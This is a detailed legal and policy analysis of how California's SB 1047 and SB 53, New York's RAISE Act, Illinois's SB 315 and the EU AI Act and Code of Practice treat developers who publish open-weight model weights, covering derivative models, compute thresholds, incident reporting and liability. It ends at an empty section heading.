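SB 1047's final definition of a derivative includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this clause would exclude a $20,000 fine-tuned copy and cover only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million yet stayed within the computing limit. The June version had no dollar figure, so the drafters probably copied the new $10 million phrase into this definition by mistake.

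Readers at the time disagreed about the clause. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech wrote that a fine-tuned model counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million, which would exclude all cheap modifications. The sponsors described a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Mowshowitz, after reading the whole bill, concluded that the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tuning below the thresholds.

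The literal reading would not have helped the original developer much. The developer's tests had to assess "post-training modifications", which the bill defined separately to include fine-tuning at any price and the removal of safeguards. The duty to withhold also applied to the original model, which could "materially enable" a harm even if the stranger's version was not a derivative under the bill. Nobody can train a $100 million model for $20,000, so the stranger's version would get nearly all its abilities from the original.

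The original developer was therefore most probably still responsible for a cheap modification of its model. Calvin explained that the company would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the company would not have caused the harm. Few attackers could do that, so a more useful defence would be that another published model would have served the attacker equally well.

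### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In February the bill's safety standard required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. On 5 June the drafters changed this to "reasonable assurance" that the model had none, which they said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". They also changed the aim of a developer's safety protocol from preventing critical harms to preventing an unreasonable risk of them.

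In August, Wiener replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". The protocol now had to describe measures that would fulfil the developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk. A court would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: how good the protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

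Wiener removed the perjury provision at the same time. Developers would have submitted annual "statements of compliance" to the attorney general, and the bill created no new criminal liability. The change answered Ng's objection that nobody could swear to the harms a model might enable. Developers would still have had to assess those harms in writing, along with the risk that their protocols would fail to prevent them.

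These changes answer premise 3, since a developer can take reasonable care without preventing every misuse. In the example, the company would have a good case that it had taken reasonable care if it had run a worst-case test and found little danger, but not if it had tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests, because the bill required it to consider modification.

Under early versions of SB 1047, developers had to "refrain" from releasing an unreasonably risky model. The Assembly committee worried that this only required them to try, so it substituted an outright prohibition, which stayed in the final text. A company that had taken every available precaution could still break this rule by releasing a model if its own tests showed that cheap fine-tuning made it dangerous. The final restriction was therefore conditional, and whether it would have stopped many releases depends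 on how courts interpreted unreasonable risk, particularly whether they weighed it against the benefits of publication. Mowshowitz was confident that reasonable care involves such a balance, though Understanding AI had been less sure before the August changes.

### Penalties before anyone is harmed

Under the first version of the bill, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, even if nobody had been harmed. A paperwork error involving a $100 million model could in principle have led to a $10 million penalty.

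From August, the bill applied these penalties only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The percentages stayed the same but now applied to the cost of computing alone. Mowshowitz called this a big compromise, because serious fines would mostly come after a disaster that the bill was supposed to prevent.

The change makes it less likely that a mistake that hurt nobody would ruin a developer, so it helps with the affordability part of premise 3. It does much less for a company worried about the stranger's modified copy. If that copy enabled a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, the penalty for a first violation would be at most about $10 million, but the attorney general could also recover damages for the harm itself and punitive damages.

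The final text of SB 1047 voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the model, so a company releasing open weights could not use its licence to do this. The same rule applied to closed developers, but they could at least refuse to serve customers they considered risky.

The attorney general could also ask a court for an order to stop a violation. The bill's first version allowed such orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat, and mentioned deletion of the model's weights as a possible remedy. The final version dropped both the condition and the mention of deletion. Calvin explained that California courts grant these orders only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so they would still be hard to obtain.

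An order against an open-weight model is useful only before the weights are published, and the bill gave the attorney general little warning. Developers had to submit a redacted safety protocol before training began, but they could submit the statement with their risk assessment results up to 30 days after release. To block a release, the attorney general would have had to demand more information early or learn of the danger from a whistleblower. Unlike a licensing system, the bill did not require an official to approve a model before its weights were released.

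### How each side judged the final bill

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Few opponents had changed their minds after the redrafts. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, as did prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, who thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support such requirements.

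LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reported that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had worked with Wiener on the bill but still believed it threatened open-source AI. After the veto, Mozilla told Roll Call that the wording would probably have shut out "players building on open source", from Meta to universities and non-profits. The bill would have affected these groups differently. Meta would have had duties as soon as it trained a large enough model. A university that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had none, so it could have lost out only if Meta or a similar developer stopped publishing weights.

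In an *Open Letter* asking for a veto, critics likewise predicted that the bill would stifle open-source development. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a more detached analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, also predicted effects beyond the largest models, including on open-source ones.

Anthropic had proposed many of the August changes. It concluded that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Other supporters thought the amendments had weakened it too much.

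Wiener continued to defend the bill by pointing to its thresholds, which would exempt most start-ups, but those thresholds did not help companies that wanted to publish a $100 million model.

The $100 million threshold might eventually have exempted some of these companies. Until June, the bill also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, regardless of cost. Wiener replaced that test with the cost threshold. Understanding AI pointed out that as computing became cheaper, developers could train increasingly powerful models for less than $100 million without any obligations under the bill. This is the only revision that weakens premise 4, the claim that the covered developers are the ones who would publish the strongest open models. But it does so by leaving powerful models unregulated, which is hard to consider a success for a safety law.

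### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, which removed the threat that open-source advocates had seen in it. Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, but Newsom did not give the advocates' argument as a reason for it.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. Newsom did not mention open-source models,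 published weights, fine-tuning or derivatives in the message.

At a Salesforce conference on 17 September, shortly before the veto, Newsom expressed concern about a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community", according to Covington & Burling. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quotes his broader concern at the same event that California could lose its dominance in AI. The open-source objection may well have influenced his decision, but the veto did not establish that SB 1047 would have ended open-weight release. No court had to decide who was responsible for a $20,000 modification.

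The reasons Newsom did give are awkward for defenders of open weights, because the size thresholds he criticized kept nearly all open-source developers outside the bill. A law that followed his advice and looked at a model's risks "regardless of these factors" could have covered many of them. The following year, the legislature instead passed SB 53, which kept a high computing threshold and relied mainly on transparency.

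## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require of open-weight developers

A developer can publish the weights of a frontier model and still comply with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they wrote, and report certain facts before and after a release. None requires a developer to prevent misuse of other people's copies, and none lets an official block a release because the model is too dangerous.

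California's legislature passed SB 53 without SB 1047's shutdown duty, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's pre-training duties. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. New York and Illinois then copied most of California's wording. The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

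| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

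BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, reports the California penalty, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports the Illinois penalties. These penalties are small for the companies the laws target. They also don't increase with the damage caused, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general could have recovered damages for a catastrophe on top of the penalty.

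### Which publishers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue, from any business, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and the main penalties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer mainly has to publish a few basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

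OpenAI, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million, and their largest models have almost certainly passed the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the duties apply to frontier models, and many of the models these companies have published used too little training compute to qualify. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would have needed about 3,300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The largest Llama model of 2024, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, would have needed only about 41 trillion. OpenAI could therefore release another model like gpt-oss without publishing a transparency report under any of these laws.

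The position of the Chinese publishers is less clear. Alibaba's revenue is well above the threshold, but younger companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI may fall below it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but whether it passed the compute threshold also depends on how many of them it uses at a time and how much text it was trained on. New York must publish a list of the large developers that register, which should resolve some of these cases. Non-profit publishers such as the Allen Institute for AI train much smaller models and appear to fall below both thresholds.

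Being based abroad does little to exempt a developer from these laws. SB 53 defines a frontier developer without mentioning where it is based. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and a publisher of weights can't stop a New Yorker from running a copy. In practice, though, an American state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when doing academic research on AI.

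The thresholds could change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the department's page on the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider input from the open-source community and whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. Only the legislature can act on its recommendations. Legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need legislation too, so small open-weight publishers can't assume that their exemption is permanent. The Center for Data Innovation warns in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models.

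### Publishing weights counts as deployment

Under all three laws, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, which clearly includes publishing weights. Sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, and Illinois adds research to this exception. A developer can therefore give selected testers access before its transparency report is due.

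The definition works less well when a developer hosts a model for the public first and publishes the weights two months later. The report is due before or when a developer deploys a "new" frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. By the time the weights are published, the model is arguably neither, although its risks have changed because people can now run it without the host's filters and monitoring. The developer might not owe a second report. But leaving the first one unchanged would be unwise if it presented those filters as a safeguard, because all three laws prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

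### A framework the developer has to follow

Large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about that risk and how they use outside evaluators. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which government trusts companies to design their own practices but has the means to check what they say about those practices.

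The framework is binding, however. A company that promises not to publish the weights of a model above a certain level of danger breaks the law if it publishes them anyway. So does a company that copies a framework written for hosted models, promising to monitor users and cut off abusers, and then releases weights without separate rules for them. These commitments are the closest the three laws come to a ban on release, but each company writes its own and can change them if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore lower its standard and release the model. The public would see the change, and a state could penalise the developer for misleading statements, but not for choosing the lower standard.

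One of the ten topics is security against theft of or tampering with model weights. All three laws require this only for "unreleased" weights; it would be absurd to require it for weights that anyone can download. The developer has to describe and follow its protections until it publishes the weights, and the requirement continues to apply to any versions it keeps back. If a developer used removable modules to publish a model without virology knowledge, the complete version would still need protection, as would a deliberately dangerous version built for a worst-case test, provided these were frontier models.

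### What happened to New York's bar on risky releases

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared it with bills in California and Michigan and found that all three had shifted from liability towards transparency, but singled out New York's for barring some releases. The prohibition was the strongest restriction on open weights to pass a state legislature since SB 1047.

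The legislature repealed the bar in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise, and she signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March amendment replaced the entire article containing the bar, and the new text doesn't mention unreasonable risk. Legislators say in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but they attached no duty or penalty to that statement.

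Hochul explained that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint was about vague drafting, so the removal of the bar is poor evidence that she accepted the argument about open weights, although it did eliminate the provision to which that argument applied best. MultiState notes that the changes also removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines, but kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

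New York's law did keep a different prohibition, which bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without registering and paying their share of the cost of running the law. Registration requires names, addresses and major owners, but no evidence that a model is safe. A company that fails to register can owe $1,000 a day. The office that administers the law can also consider further reporting requirements, but that power would be hard to interpret as allowing it to forbid releases.

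The final text also helps publishers by preserving a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm, such as the person who stripped a model's safeguards. But the Act leaves duties under other laws intact, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### One release under all three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to publish the weights on 1 June 2028, when all three laws will fully apply. It would have to do the following:

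1. Register with New York and Illinois, and pay each state its share of the administrative costs.
2. Publish a framework and protect the weights until release in the way the framework describes.
3. Assess the model's catastrophic risks, and review the results and its safeguards when deciding whether to release it.
4. Publish a transparency report by the time the weights go online. This gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois requires the summaries in machine-readable form.
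5. Report serious incidents by the deadlines in the table, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
6. Review the framework and hire an independent auditor every year, and normally send a summary of the risks from its own internal use of frontier models every three months.

None of the laws specifies a test for the third step. A worst-case test like OpenAI's is the sensible choice, because the company is making the model available for others to modify and the definition of catastrophic risk covers deployment. A company that tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests might still comply if it had committed to nothing more in its framework, but it would have to be careful not to present the results as evidence about what modified copies could do.

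The laws don't require the company to trace copies, repair them or take them back. Suppose that in December 2028 a stranger removes the model's refusals and uses the model's expert help to release a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people. That exceeds the laws' threshold of 50, so the company would have to report the incident once it learned enough to believe that its model had contributed. It could argue that a modified copy is no longer one of "its" models, but reporting would be safer. None of the three laws would penalize it for the injuries themselves.

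If the attack injured only ten people, whether the developer had to report it might depend on the model's licence. An "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that leads to bodily injury is also a reportable incident. This rule would be hard to apply if the licence allowed any modification, but it might cover the stranger's changes if the licence prohibited removing safeguards. The company with the stricter licence would then have more to report, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended.

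### When someone who fine-tunes becomes a frontier developer

The 10²⁶ operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also reads the threshold as covering both. This stops a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones. It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count only its own computing or also the original developer's.

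| Fine-tuning of a published model | Counting only the fine-tuner's computing | Adding the original training |
|---|---|---|
| A bank uses 10²¹ operations on a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| A software company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
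| A laboratory uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations on any published model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, the bank's fine-tuning would cost about $1,000. If the bank had to count the original training as well, and its revenue was above $500 million, it would become a large frontier developer. It would then need a framework, two registrations and an annual audit, even if it was only building a customer-service assistant. Banks would have a good reason to avoid open-weight models of that size, so this reading could damage the market for those models even though their publishers could comply.

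The California and New York texts suggest that the original training does not count toward the bank's total. They define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The bank itself used only 10²¹ operations, and someone else used the rest. Illinois left those words out and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the specification, which makes it easier to argue that the original training should be included. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking the other two, so the drafters were probably shortening the sentence rather than trying to cover businesses like the bank. The Illinois legislature could remove the doubt by adding the missing words.

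If only the fine-tuner's computing counts, nobody in the software company's case is a frontier developer. The finished model is above the threshold, but the original developer stayed below it and the software company used only a fifth of the threshold amount. The stranger who spends $20,000 stripping a model's safeguards would also have no duties. Under SB 1047, the original developer would most probably have been responsible for that copy. The state laws have no concept of a derivative model and don't make anyone responsible for one.

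### Whether paperwork weighs more on open releases

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI start-ups, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI bills impose costly administrative processes without making products much safer. It thinks start-ups and open-source developers are least able to avoid the burden, since they can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers. The revenue threshold removes most of this burden for small developers. A large publisher of weights can't easily keep them out of one state either, but the obligations it would face are registration, reports and an audit. Even if the audit cost $1 million a year, that would be 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

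Without an accepted standard for publishing weights, an auditor used to hosted services might treat missing usage logs as a failure. The Illinois law reduces this risk somewhat, because the auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act's transparency section, including its own framework, not whether the model is safe enough to release. A company can therefore largely set the standard for its audit by explaining in its framework how it handles published weights. The company must also keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. For published weights that may mean keeping it forever, though storing a document costs little.

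California also considered requiring audits from 2030, in a version of SB 53 that went before the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Even with that requirement, the committee's analysts called the bill "light-touch". The final law requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside evaluators.

A more serious objection is that the disclosure laws add more to the legal risk of publishing a dangerous model's weights than to the risk of hosting it. Worrying test results can already count against a developer in a negligence case, and the laws require the developer to publish a summary of them. Closed developers must publish one too, but they can restrict access if problems emerge later.

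Developers must file the quarterly risk summaries whether or not they publish any weights, because the summaries cover a company's internal use of its models. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed.

Supporters present the laws as modest. The Daily Herald reports that the Illinois bill's House sponsor defended it as a set of safeguards, not a ban on the technology. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sympathetic to business, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a broad consensus among states and foreign governments, though they still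 disagree about definitions and scope.

Critics can fairly reply that calling the law a starting point implies that more rules will follow. Ziosi writes that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and hopes that the evidence it produces will inform later policy. Legislators will have a stronger case for restoring something like New York's bar on risky releases if incident reports from 2027 and 2028 show modified open-weight models causing serious harm. If the reports show little such harm, open-weight developers will have better evidence against a bar than they had in 2024.

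## What European Union law requires of open-weight developers

The European Union requires more of open-weight developers than the American states do. Under its AI Act, a company with one of the most advanced models has to reduce serious risks as well as describe them, even if it publishes the weights. The Act has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

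These duties fall on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading weights to a public repository as making a model available. A provider can be based anywhere, and it can be covered even if it charges nothing, as long as it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity.

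### The open-source exemption

The AI Act sets basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

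The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the legal text as of 27 July 2026, exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on their models. These providers also do not need to appoint an authorised representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

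Many open-weight models don't qualify as open-source under these rules. The licence has to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, and the Commission cites this kind of user threshold as an example of a disqualifying term. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, which includes a security review for very large hosts, is harder to classify. The Commission accepts proportionate and objective safety restrictions, but it might see a rule based on revenue as commercial.

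The Act separately requires AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the content they generate. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* notes that the exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover this part of the Act. The duty falls on whoever provides a finished system, such as an image app, and weights alone are not a system until somebody adds an interface. The Act therefore largely avoids the de facto ban that critics of marking duties feared in 2023. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

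### Where the exemption ends

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could cause widespread damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer operations if they are just as capable.

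Training the largest Llama model of 2024 took almost four times this threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By the estimate used earlier for the American laws, gpt-oss-120b probably fell below the threshold, because OpenAI would have had to train it on about 330 trillion tokens to reach it. Kimi K3 would exceed the threshold if Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens and the model used only 2% of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

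Under Recital 104 of the EU AI Act, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. This fits the purpose of the exemption for open models. Published weights let outsiders examine a model, which is a reason to spare its developer some paperwork, but they don't make the model harder to misuse.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the provider of such a model must do in addition to the basic duties:

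- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and misuse

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It can then argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a provider well behind the frontier could avoid the extra duties even with a model larger than the 2024 Llama. The provider must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

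This way of avoiding the systemic-risk duties matters more as computing gets cheaper. The experts who drafted the EU's safety code in 2025 assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the threshold.

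### What the Code of Practice expects before release

The Act gives little detail on how to assess or mitigate systemic risk, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers both in detail. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission endorsed it. Following it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial site by one of the vice-chairs of the drafting process, provides the full text.

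A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must define measurable levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. It must do this for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; mass manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. It may release a model only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment or that people disable its safeguards, both of which are much more likely when the weights are published.

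Several provisions require the developer to consider how others might modify the model. The Code lists the release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of risk. The developer's tests must draw out what the relevant attackers could get from the model, and the Code gives fine-tuning as one method. If the developer relies on a safeguard to make the risk acceptable, it must test whether the safeguard survives such attacks. These requirements amount to a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too.

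The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the developer plans to distribute the model. Refusals and monitoring may be enough for a hosted model, but refusals that a stranger can remove for a few thousand dollars clearly wouldn't be enough for an open-weight model that is dangerous without them. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and initially withholding the weights, both of which an open-weight developer can do.

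Justifying a release by pointing to rival models is harder under EU law than it would be under American negligence law. The Code allows a lighter assessment for a model no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". But the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the Commission's AI Office. In either case, the developer needs detailed information about how the reference model works. A company releasing a model similar to Kimi K3 could therefore not use K3 as a reference unless Moonshot had completed the full process and shared enough information. The company could still mention K3 in its ordinary risk analysis, which under the Code should consider what other models on the market can do.

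Under the Code, a developer can stop protecting a model against theft once it has published the weights. It also doesn't have to follow the Code's security measures for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

### Monitoring and incident reports after release

The Code requires developers to monitor a model after release. Most of the methods it suggests don't involve watching users, so developers can use them even when the weights are published. They can search software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse, collect complaints, pay people who find flaws and support outside research. They have to monitor the model in use only within products they run themselves.

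Outside evaluators need free access to the model, and publishing the weights is one way to provide it. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The developer can give them that version privately.

An initial report on a serious incident is due within two days if the model led to a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or to property. The period starts when the developer learns of the model's involvement. A single death is enough to require a report, whereas the American state laws set a far higher threshold for a catastrophe.

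The Code allows for developers who have no usage logs. It requires information only "to the best of their knowledge" and lets them record what they don't know. It doesn't specify whether a copy modified by someone else is still the developer's model, but it does require developers to make it easy for people who modify a model to report incidents. That requirement would make little sense if modified copies were irrelevant.

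If new evidence undermines the case for release, the developer must reassess the risks and take measures that can include withdrawing or recalling the model. The Act defines both terms, for AI systems, as measures "aiming" to stop distribution or use. An open-weight developer could probably satisfy that wording by taking down its files, asking hosting sites to remove copies and warning users, even though private copies would keep running.

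### When a modifier becomes responsible

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

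The table applies this test to a published model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The first two modifications were used earlier to compare versions of SB 1047.

| Modification | Share of original compute | Provider if the original compute is known? | Provider if it is not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals for $20,000, with 2 × 10²² operations | 0.02% | No | No |
| Adapting the model for $12 million, with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 30% | No | Yes |
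| A larger adaptation, with 4 × 10²⁵ operations | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The final version of SB 1047 would have made the second company responsible for its model, but the company falls just below the EU's threshold. If the original developer kept its training compute secret and no one could estimate it, the threshold would be a tenth as high and the same company would become a provider. Open-weight developers who publish the figure therefore protect their customers from unexpected duties.

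A modifier who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model has all the duties described above, including notifying the Commission. For other models, the modifier only has to document their own changes and training data.

The person who removes the refusals for $20,000 almost certainly isn't a provider. The Commission's FAQ explains the rule entirely in terms of compute, although one could argue that removing refusals changes the systemic risk significantly, whatever it costs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, probably meaning the original document, issued on 18 July 2025.

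The guidelines don't specify what the original provider owes when someone makes a smaller modification. The best clue is the Commission's reason for the threshold, that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a larger modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Read together with the Code, the guidelines require the provider to test what cheap fine-tuning could do, choose safeguards accordingly, monitor for misuse and report incidents. The provider doesn't have to assess or repair each modified copy. Premise 1 is therefore partly true of the AI Act, which requires the original provider to take modified copies into account but doesn't make it pay for the harm they cause.

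### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, govern compensation. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Businesses can't claim for their own losses, so the directive would do little for a company hit by a cyberattack.

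The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data counts as commercial. A university that publishes a model purely for research should be exempt. If a company later builds that model into a commercial product, the company, not the university, is responsible for defects. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company such as Meta or OpenAI when it gives weights away partly to attract customers to its other products. Such a company would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

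Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or makes an existing one worse.

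This fits badly with the Code. A careful open-weight developer will have foreseen that people would remove the model's refusals, and tested for it. A court could then find that the removal was not a substantial modification, leaving the original developer as the only manufacturer. The directive also treats a modification as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it. Open-source licences authorise nearly all modifications, so these could count as within the developer's control. A judge might reject that argument when the modifier is a criminal, but the directive's text doesn't rule it out.

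Even so, an injured person must normally prove that the original model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. Courts may sometimes presume a defect, for example when the manufacturer won't disclose relevant evidence. A model isn't obviously defective just because a determined person can misuse it. The directive therefore creates a real but uncertain risk for commercial publishers. That risk is much smaller than it would be under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, which doesn't require a defect.

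### Who signed the Code

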